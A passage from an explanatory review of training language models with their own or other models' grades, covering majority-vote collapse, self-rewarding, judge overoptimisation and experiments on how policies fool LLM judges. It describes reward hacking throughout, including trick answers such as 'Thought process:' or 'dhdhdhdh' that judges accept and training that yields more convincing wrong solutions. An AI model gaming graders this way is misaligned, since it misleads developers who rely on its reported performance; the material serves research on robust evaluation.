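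If one wrong answer makes up 45% of the samples and the right answer 30%, the wrong answer will usually be the most common in a group of 32. Every right answer then gets 0, so the TPR is 0, the FPR is 45/70, or 0.64, and J is −0.64. Training on these grades makes the policy worse. The right answer will be the most common by luck in about one group in seven, too few to reverse the trend.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) proves that majority-vote training on a single question converges on the answer that was most common at the start, whether or not it is right. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that each update makes it more common. In the theory, the odds of the majority answer can grow by a factor of up to e^(1/β) in each round, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the factor is 2, the right answer in the first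 example rises from 40% to 57%, 73% and 84% over three rounds. In the second example, the wrong answer rises from 45% to 87% over three rounds, while the right one falls from 30% to 7%.

The vote is therefore informative only where a model's mistakes are scattered, which is probably least true of the questions it finds hardest.

### Improvement followed by collapse

In practice, this kind of training works surprisingly well at first. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems from other sets. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the three training sets, it did as well as a model trained with the correct answers.

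On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the highest possible reward because the model's answers to a question always match each other. Training with the correct answers on the same problems kept improving the model past that point.

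He et al. saw the same rise and fall with five ways of rewarding a model for agreeing with itself or being confident, though the failures differed. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote very short answers, since each extra word lowers that probability. Rewards for low average uncertainty led it to repeat itself. Tuning the training settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps.

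Some runs do not collapse. When He and colleagues trained on 128 problems or fewer, accuracy held up for all 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. Shafayat and colleagues offer a plausible reason. With few problems, the model soon gives the same answer each time it tries a given problem, so every advantage becomes 0 and learning stops. With thousands of problems, it is easier for the model to adopt one answer for everything. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to problems affecting one another when a model trains on them together, and finds a sharp threshold in the number of problems. It also finds that models which start out confident do not collapse, so collapse may not be inevitable, although He and colleagues concluded that it is. Its theory could rank runs by risk, but its predictions matched the outcomes no more often than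 a rule of always predicting collapse.

Training can also be stable without improving the model, because a model that has stopped learning won't collapse, and a model can be confident in wrong answers. The remedies that worked for Shafayat and colleagues mostly preserved early gains. One was to stop training when accuracy fell on a small set of problems with known answers. Another was to take the votes once from the original model and keep them fixed. Training only on the easiest third of the problems worked best, and brought the model close to the performance it reached when trained with correct answers on the whole set. None of these remedies helps much with problems that the original model usually gets wrong.

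### Models that grade their own writing

Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it cannot be used to grade essays. *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, from 2024, was the best-known early attempt to have a model grade its own work. Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B to answer questions and grade answers, using a few thousand examples based on human-written answers and human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new question, scored each out of five, and was trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers by direct preference optimization.

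GPT-4 compared the model's answers with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of the comparisons after the first round, which used only the human examples, then 15.4% and 20.4% after two rounds of training on its own grades. A further round raised the win rate to 23.0%, a gain about half as large as the previous round's. The model showed little or no improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning, where a gain would have been the best evidence against the circularity objection. Since the final grader was another model, some of the improvement may have been in writing answers that such models rate highly.

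Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, tried a newer version with Qwen3-8B. The model ranks its own answers by pairwise comparison, and also earns a reward for verdicts that fit the overall ranking. After a few dozen steps, its length-adjusted win rate on the same benchmark rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. When Ou and colleagues ran the 2024 method on this model without the human examples, the model ended at 51.3%, slightly below where it began. The original's gains may therefore have depended more on the human examples than the name "self-rewarding" suggests. SERL's extra reward is again for consistency, which doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are correct.

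Tasks with easily checked answers provide better evidence against the objection. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), also known as RLSR, used calculus problems from the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee. Finding an integral can take ingenuity, but checking one only requires differentiating it. GPT-4o, which scored 42% on the exam, graded the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already scored 50%. GPT-4o had no access to the correct answers and stayed frozen. The Qwen model rose to 67% and was still improving when the experimenters stopped training to save money.

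The judge was worse at integration than the policy, so it could not have passed on its own skill. The size of the gain is uncertain. The exam has only 20 problems, so a gain of 17 percentage points means three or four more solved, and the policy had trained on 9,000 variants of those same problems. The final score was below the usual qualifying mark of 73%, so the policy had not reached the level of the best human performers.

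When Simonds and colleagues used an ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B as both policy and frozen judge, the policy improved to 43% and then levelled off, which they attribute to the judge. They also tried Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy learned to exploit the judge under three of the four grading prompts they wrote. Under the fourth, it improved about as much as when a program checked the answers.

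He and colleagues also trained models on Countdown, where self-grading kept improving the policy without the collapse they had seen with voting and confidence. The judge's verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, and then recovered. A Qwen3 model already trained to follow instructions went from just over 60% to more than 80% on Countdown. Checking a Countdown answer takes only simple arithmetic, however good the policy gets at the puzzle. DeepSeekMath-V2 also relies on checking being easier than solving, and uses self-verification as a reward for writing proofs.

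### Sharpening or new ability

Accuracy can rise because a model more often gives good answers that it already gave sometimes, or because it solves problems that it could not solve before. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) introduced the name "sharpening" for training that shifts a model towards the answers it rates highest itself. Sharpening helps if models have hidden knowledge, meaning that they can recognise good answers but seldom produce them.

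Researchers try to tell whether training has taught a model to solve new problems or only sharpened it, making right answers it could already produce more likely. They give the model several attempts at each question and measure pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is right. Sharpening raises pass@1, but it should leave pass@k unchanged for large k, or lower it if rare right answers disappear. If the model has learned to solve new problems, pass@k should also rise at large k.

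Most of the evidence points to sharpening. In repeated rounds of self-grading on GSM8K, Song and colleagues found that pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. The generation-verification gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in a 72-billion-parameter model as in a 7-billion-parameter one. Some of the apparent improvement in the smaller models was only better formatting of the final answer.

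Wang and colleagues tracked a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote its own problems and graded its answers by majority vote. Pass@1 peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. Over the same rounds, pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions in eight attempts fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Between rounds 2 and 4, however, pass@8 rose by 1.6 points as pass@1 also rose, so the early progress did not come only from narrowing the range of solutions.

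He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using its own confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, it only became surer of its original answer. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. They then trained the model on six problems where the answer with the highest reward was mostly wrong, and it began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. It is very unlikely to have learned how to solve them from those mistaken solutions. More likely, training made it more decisive in general, which helped wherever its preferred answer was correct.

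Sharpening also happens without self-grading. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yang Yue and others, which found that even training with verifiable rewards mainly favours reasoning that the original model could already sample. This fits with how sampling limits even a perfect judge.

But the distinction is less clear for long problems. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If sharpening raises the reliability of each step to 99%, it will succeed 37% of the time. The individual steps are not new, but the model can now prove something it could not have proved before in any reasonable number of attempts. The experiments on self-grading used fairly short problems and small models, so they provide little evidence of how far this could go. Sharpening on long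 proofs would require a judge that can find one wrong step in a hundred.

In the experiments so far, outside material produced gains that further self-training could not. Wang and colleagues stopped their training loop when the model's own problems contained little that was new to it, then added outside problems similar to the ones it got wrong. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by another 2.1 points.

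## How a policy learns to fool its judge

A reference-free judge can only assess whether a solution looks right. This is often a good guide, because correct reasoning tends to look better than incorrect reasoning. But some wrong solutions also look right, and training rewards them as much as correct ones. If the policy happens to write one, the reward makes similar solutions more common in the next batch. This can happen even if the policy has no information about the judge.

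Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI in its early years, made this argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that because a judge model has billions of parameters, it almost certainly gives some texts absurd scores, and reinforcement learning will find those texts. He thought developers could train against such a judge for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. He recalled one run in which the reward suddenly jumped to the maximum, as if the policy had solved all of mathematics. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into strings of "dhdhdhdh". The judge, which had never seen anything like them in training, gave them full marks.

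The obvious patch is to add "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a score of 0. Karpathy replied that the retrained judge would have an unlimited supply of other weaknesses of the same kind, although he thought they would probably get harder to find. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried such a patch in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had begun to answer every question with a phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these even though it had been given the reference answer. On questions from a range of subjects, it accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time, while Claude 4 did so 0.5% of the time.

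To make a judge harder to fool, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each one off after its first sentence and labelled it wrong. Judges trained on these examples accepted very few of the ten test phrases, none of which were in the training data. Such training can therefore protect against tricks that developers didn't list, which is more than Karpathy's argument suggests. But all ten phrases contained no mathematics, and a judge that has learned to reject empty answers may still accept a full solution with a mistake in it. The policies in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) exploited their mathematics judges with ordinary wrong solutions of this kind.

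Karpathy's step counts are too low as a general rule, though developers do limit how long they train against a learned reward. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used preference-based reward models in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in a late stage of training its R1 model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), more steps with that reward may lead to reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy first rose with the evaluator's reward, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse, but this remedy requires that some correct answers exist.

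### Overoptimisation before judge models

Developers had the same problem with ordinary reward models. In 2024, Karpathy called a reward model trained on human preferences "just a vibe check", which a policy soon learns to game (quoted on Willison's blog). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced human judgement with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and called its score the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies.

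The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score continued to climb. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it started. When Gao and colleagues simply sampled n answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the change in gold reward followed

gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. This is highest at d = α/2β and back to zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the best point throws away the entire gain. For reinforcement learning the last term is β × log d, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the best distance. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. A KL penalty did not, and had much the same effect as stopping early.

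The fall in true quality implies that the proxy's errors are systematic, so that optimising for very high scores favours worse answers. Noise alone does not explain it. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with equal spread, half of any increase in the score is real, so true quality still rises. Similarly, random mistakes by a yes/no judge slow learning, but a policy can exploit repeatable ones.

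Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found overoptimisation even without a separate reward model, in methods such as direct preference optimization. More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found that the attainable gain grows roughly as

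gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K passes log M, moving the policy further brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, so it raises the attainable gain by about 41%.

### Which mistake the policy finds first

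A judge can have a serious flaw that a policy never discovers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested 14 kinds of worthless answer, including a lone "{", "Thought process:" and a claim that an advanced algorithm had confirmed the result. Before training, they measured how often the policy wrote each kind and how often the judge accepted it, and multiplied the two rates. The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first kind it exploited had the highest product in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In one test with two planted patterns, the judge accepted one 90% of the time and the other 61%, but the policy wrote the second several times as often and exploited it first.

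The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. On a hard problem, a trick that the judge accepts may be the only one of the group's eight answers to earn a reward, in which case GRPO gives it a large advantage. Early in training, the advantage of an accepted answer was 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, where many correct answers also earned a reward. If this holds for larger models, the risk of exploitation is greatest on the problems where developers most want new ability.

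But Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from their untouched policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, contained any of the 14 patterns, and training without planted examples led to no exploitation within 300 steps. Their judges also had reference answers. The experiment is good evidence of which known trick prevails, but weaker evidence of how often a policy would find one unaided.

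### Approval up, accuracy flat

A developer who reads the policy's answers will notice a lone "{", but wrong solutions that look right are harder to catch. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that training can produce many of them. Zhou used Qwen3 models and GSM8K problems. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them itself. Direct preference optimization then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou used the correct answers only for a separate check on 1,319 test questions.

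Zhou also suppressed the policy's reasoning by switching off its thinking mode and asking only for a final answer and a short trace in a fixed format. This kept accuracy low. The 4-billion-parameter model got 21% of the test questions right, compared with 84% on a related set with its reasoning switched on.

Over two rounds, the judge's approval of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The judge's false positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and its J fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so by the end it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. In five-round experiments, approval stayed around 0.9 and accuracy still did not clearly improve.

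Since one model was both policy and judge, training might have made it a more lenient grader. Zhou ruled this out by having the original, frozen model grade the new answers. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 89% of the wrong answers written after training, compared with 65% of the wrong answers written before, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The ones that fooled the judge were neatly laid out and shorter on average than before, but contained arithmetic errors.

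A control experiment kept the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that exactly matched the key. The difference between approval and accuracy then changed by less than 0.01, so the judge's reward had caused the inflation. Accuracy rose by only three percentage points in the control. Since even exact-match rewards improved accuracy so little in such a short run, flat accuracy under the judge is not strong evidence that a judge's rewards cannot improve it.

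### Errors that fool other models

Zhou had other models grade the same answers, without further training, to test whether the policy had learned only one judge's quirks. If it had, a different judge would catch the errors.

| Judge | FPR before | FPR after | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
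| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Every judge, including models from other developers and one with 14 billion parameters, accepted more wrong answers after training than before. The panel accepted an answer only if all three of its members did, and it still passed 55% of the wrong ones. These figures come from the run with the mildest effect. Over three runs, the panel passed an average of 65% of wrong answers.

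The result for Llama is less clear than the others. Its FPR rose by only nine points, while its TPR, which is J plus FPR, fell from 0.75 to 0.65. About half of its drop in J therefore came from rejecting more right answers, perhaps because the new style of answer gave it less working to check. None of the judges was good even before training, when the best of them accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

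### Where little hacking appeared

The effect was much smaller when the policy was usually right. With reasoning on, the policy's accuracy was 76% to 88% before training, and the judge's approval rate exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 percentage points after training. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the policy was right 89% of the time and the judge approved slightly fewer answers than were correct.

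A strict judge also helped. When Llama-3.1-8B was both policy and judge, it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and its approval drifted less from its accuracy. In five runs with Gemma-3-12B that differed only in random seed, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three and did not rise in the other two. Reward hacking is therefore likely but not certain in this setting, and a developer who sees one run without it can't assume the next will be the same.

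The difference between approval and accuracy, which Zhou calls the judge-truth gap, has a simple upper limit. Let a be the policy's accuracy. Approval is simply the average reward from a yes/no judge, so

approval = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR

Subtracting a from both sides gives

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR)

The second term is the share of all answers that are right but rejected. It can only reduce the gap. The first term is largest when the judge accepts every wrong answer, which makes FPR equal to 1. Therefore

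gap ≤ 1 − a

With an accuracy of 0.2, a TPR of 0.96 and an FPR of 0.9, which are close to the rates at the end of Zhou's main experiment, approval is 0.192 + 0.72, or about 0.91. The gap between approval and accuracy is 0.71 out of a possible 0.8. If the policy were right 90% of the time and the judge had the same error rates, approval would be about 0.95 and the gap only 0.05. The judge would be just as easy to fool, but the gap would be small because the policy would give few wrong answers.

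The bound only restates the fact that approval cannot exceed 100%, so no experiment could contradict it, although Zhou describes it as falsifiable. More informatively, training came close to the bound. In the main experiment the gap reached 0.74, when the starting accuracy allowed at most 0.79. To estimate the danger before training, Zhou multiplies the judge's starting false positive rate by the policy's error rate. For the main experiment this is 0.65 × 0.79, or 0.51. Settings where this product was higher generally had larger gaps.

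On problems that no human has solved, a policy will presumably be wrong most of the time at first. The bound then allows a gap of nearly 1, and developers would have no hidden answer key to measure the gap.

### Why more judges do not help much

Having several judges vote can catch an answer that fools only one of them, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the judges share. They may share many if they all respond to the same thing, such as how plausible the answer looks.

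Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers are persuasive and half are clumsy. Each of three judges accepts 90% of the persuasive ones and 10% of the clumsy ones, so each has an FPR of 0.5. All three accept about 73% of the persuasive answers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and almost none of the clumsy ones, so a panel that requires a unanimous vote has an FPR of about 0.37. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, it would be 0.125. If training then makes 90% of the wrong answers persuasive, the panel's FPR rises to about 0.66.

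A larger panel would lower that figure, but it would also reject more right answers. If each judge accepts 90% of the right answers, the panel of three accepts 73% of them and has a J of about 0.07, compared with 0.08 for a single judge. Zhou proves a more general result for judges that respond to one shared signal of plausibility. Under any voting rule in which an extra vote in favour can never turn acceptance into rejection, the panel is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible that answer is, and it accepts nearly all the answers that every member finds convincing.

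Real judges share more than one weakness and differ in others, so the proof is only an approximation. If the judges' mistakes in Zhou's experiment had been unrelated, the panel would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers instead of 55%. The overlap between their mistakes therefore explains only a small part of the panel's failure. Most of it came from each judge's own high FPR, which training against one judge had raised for the others too.

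Training directly against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The false positive rate of a fourth judge, Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, also rose from 0.56 to 0.85. The policy had found answers that models of this kind tend to accept, rather than a separate trick for each judge. Debate, which Zachary Kenton and colleagues studied in 2024, differs from a panel in that a second model can point out the error to the judge.

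Judges' mistakes also overlap when no policy has trained against them. The finding that nine judges are worth about two independent votes comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is

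effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9/4.1, or 2.2 votes. However many similar judges a developer adds, the total can't exceed 1/φ, or 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through overlapping errors, even when Kohli used the correct answers to combine them. Many of these questions are ambiguous enough for people to disagree, so some apparent shared errors may be defensible readings that most annotators did not choose. The same pattern appeared on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, which suggests that ambiguity is not the whole explanation.

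### A judge that answers first

In Zhou's experiments, telling the judge to solve the problem itself before grading, and to reject when uncertain, was not enough to stop it from relying on the policy's answer. Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers that training had produced. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false positive rate dropped to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's solution.

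The 1.2% comes from a sample of 128 questions and probably represents a single wrong answer, but the larger tests gave similar results. On all 1,319 test questions, Zhou hid the policy's solution and let the judge solve each problem alone. The judge then accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones, for a J of 0.96. The same model had a J of 0.06 when it graded solutions normally. Llama-3.1-8B's J also rose, from 0.08 to 0.91, when it had to commit to an answer first.

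Matching works because there are many ways to be wrong. A judge with an independent answer can accept a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake, so its FPR is at most its own error rate:

FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, so a judge that compared the policy's answers with its own independent solutions should have an FPR of at most 0.07. The judge that was only told to solve the problem first had an FPR of 0.719, about ten times that limit, so it can't have been making this comparison. Zhou concludes that seeing an answer draws the judge towards it, an effect known as anchoring.

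Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. The ordinary judge had to reply with two scores and a short explanation, in at most 256 tokens. If the judge told to solve the problem used the same format, it may have had little room to work through the problem before giving its score. Some of the improvement could then come from letting the judge reason, and some from replacing its verdict with a mechanical comparison. Either way, asking a judge to work independently is weaker than making the reward depend on its having done so. A widely used prompt, reprinted in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), already asks the judge to write its own answer before comparing two chatbots' answers, but lets the judge decide how much its own answer should count.

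Zhou also used the independent judge to supply the reward in training. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and its FPR did not rise as the policy trained. With an ordinary judge in the same setting, the FPR rose from 0.65 to 0.89. Accuracy stayed roughly flat under the new reward too, so the experiment shows that the independent judge prevents this kind of hacking, but not that it makes the policy better at mathematics.

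A judge may still reward a policy's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one. In Zhou's experiments the judge could reason and the policy could not, which probably made their mistakes less similar. A policy that reasons the way its judge does would share more of the judge's mistakes.

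### What the repair costs

A judge that must find the answer itself can reward only answers that it can find. This protection against fooling therefore also limits the policy to roughly the judge's own ability, though that inference goes beyond what Zhou tested. If the policy, after many attempts, solves a problem that the judge never solves, its answer won't match the judge's, and the correct solution gets a reward of 0. If the judge always makes the same mistake on a problem, any attempt that repeats the mistake gets a reward of 1, and training teaches the policy the judge's error.

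The ceiling can be higher than the judge's usual accuracy. If the judge solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, its TPR on that problem is 0.1. If its other nine attempts end in scattered wrong answers, it might match a given wrong answer from the policy only 1% of the time, so J is 0.09. Because J is positive, the policy can in theory become more reliable on the problem than the judge. The judge can also make several attempts or think for longer. But if it never reaches the right answer, its TPR is 0, so J cannot be positive and training does not help.

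Zhou's programming experiment tested progressively weaker judges. A policy with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. There was no training, but picking the highest-rated program also favors programs that the judge wrongly approves. When the policy judged its own programs, the gap between approval and the share that passed the unit tests grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.59 with 16, while the share that passed hardly changed. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

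A judge that relies on its own beliefs can also reject many correct answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge had to find errors in answers without access to the text they drew on. It wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers when given only the answer, and 54% when also given the question. The question contained no evidence about whether the answer was correct, but it apparently prompted the judge to form its own answer and treat that as the reference. A policy more accurate than this judge would lose reward when its correct answers differed from the judge's.

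The commit-first rule also stops the judge from benefiting when an answer is easier to check than to find. A judge that cannot factor 8,051 would reject 83 × 97 under this rule, although it could confirm the answer with one multiplication. That multiplication is a counterexample to Zhou's argument that a reference-free judge must either find an answer independently or be open to this kind of exploitation. The judge uses the policy's answer, but a persuasive explanation cannot change the product. The same is true of checking an integral by differentiating it, which is how GPT-4o could train a better integrator than itself in the MIT Integration Bee experiment.

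Such checks exist only for some problems, and the judge has to carry them out instead of judging by appearances. Essays, advice and most proofs don't end in a short answer that two models could match, so the commit-first rule doesn't apply to them directly either. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit in advance to a marking scheme or to tests that a program can run, but has not tried this in training.

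## Whether a more capable judge is harder to fool

Most of the judges in these experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so developers might hope a better judge would solve the problem. There are two accounts of what would make a judge better for this purpose.

On the first account, how hard a judge is to fool depends on how much more capable it is than the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy, and found that it sped up when they weakened their judge further. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modeled the chance that one system successfully oversees another as a function of the difference between their ratings, as in chess.

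On the second account, the policy's ability hardly matters. Training exploits the wrong answers that the judge accepts, so the speed and extent of the hacking depend on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones.

Both accounts predict that a stronger judge will help if the policy stays the same, because the judge's skill and its lead over the policy both increase. They disagree about what happens if developers upgrade the policy and the judge together and the lead stays constant. The first account predicts that the new judge will be as easy to fool as the old one, and the second predicts that it will be harder to fool.

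Whether a judge must be more capable than the policy it grades affects whether this method can go past human level. If it must, the method stops working when the policy catches up with the best judge available. If the judge only needs to be good at grading, a policy could become better than its judge at solving problems and still learn from its verdicts, as the Qwen model trained on integrals with GPT-4o as its judge did.

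### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Haosen Wang tested the two accounts against each other in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026). He trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with GRPO. Before training, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy solved 33% of 200 test problems and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 61%. He paired them with eight frozen judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations. The judges saw no reference answers and replied "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. The reward rose with the probability the judge gave to "yes".

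Average accuracy on the test problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any pair at any point in training. The judge's approval of the same answers rose in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded it. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, approval of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With the smallest OLMo judge, approval reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

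Wang then repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges were probably why it didn't improve in the other runs. The smaller policy's accuracy rose by only 0.022, which could be chance. Its flat accuracy with the judges is weak evidence against them, because 150 steps may have been too few for it to learn with any reward.

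The policies' answers to the training problems did become more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairs, which a developer could have mistaken for learning. A policy samples its training answers with some randomness, whereas Wang's test always took the most probable next token. When he sampled the test answers randomly too, 50 steps of training with the 3-billion-parameter judge raised the two policies' accuracy by 13 and 23 percentage points. Without random sampling, the gains were 0.4 and 3.5 points, small enough to be chance. Most of the apparent progress was therefore sharpening, meaning that the policies more often gave answers they already favored. Training with the true answers had the same effect at that stage, so sharpening alone is not a sign of reward hacking.

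A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a wrong solution in which every step was correct until the last sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. In a sample of 220 accepted answers, the first error was a wrong approach to the problem in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28.

### How far and how fast

To measure how far each policy had fooled its judge, Wang fixed a threshold before training at which the judge accepted 80% of the policy's right answers. He then tracked the FPR at that threshold and computed

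fooled fraction = (FPR − starting FPR) / (1 − starting FPR)

This is 0 if the judge rejects wrong answers as well as it did at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. He measured the judge's skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. The results for the smaller policy were as follows.

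| Judge | AUC before training | Steps until the fooled fraction reached 0.5 | Average fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | not reached in 3 of 4 runs | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 44 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 25 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 39 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 19 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |

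Judges with a higher AUC were generally harder to fool. Over all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69, where −1 would mean that a higher AUC always came with a lower fooled fraction. The 95% interval ran from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between the judge's lead and the fooled fraction was −0.30, and its interval included zero. The larger judge did better within each family, but size was a poor predictor across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had fooled fractions from 0.37 to 0.85.

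The effect on accuracy roughly fits the theory of J. A judge's J can't be higher than 1 − FPR. With the smallest Qwen2.5 judge, the FPR rose to 0.99, so J was at most 0.01, and the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the FPR was 0.47, and accuracy started and ended at 33%. The comparison is only approximate because the reward was a probability rather than a yes or no.

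The speed of the hacking was harder to reconcile with the first account. Wang had chosen two comparisons in advance in which the judge with the larger lead had the lower AUC. He defined the lead as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. In the first comparison, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter one had a lead of 1.49 over the larger policy. On the first account, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have taken at least as long to fool. Instead, its fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the other judge. In the second comparison, the judge with the larger lead also reached 0.5 sooner, after 19 steps compared with 37.

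The ratio of 3.5 probably exaggerates the difference, because the 7-billion-parameter judge's fooled fraction levelled off at about 0.4, just below the threshold. Wang later added a threshold of 0.3, which gave a ratio of 2.6.

These comparisons suggest that the lead is not the whole explanation, but they do not establish the second account. Wang used only two policies, so his measure of the lead is the judge's AUC in log-odds minus one of two constants, and the lead and the AUC mostly rise and fall together. He could not formally separate their effects with 12 pairs and two to four runs per pair.

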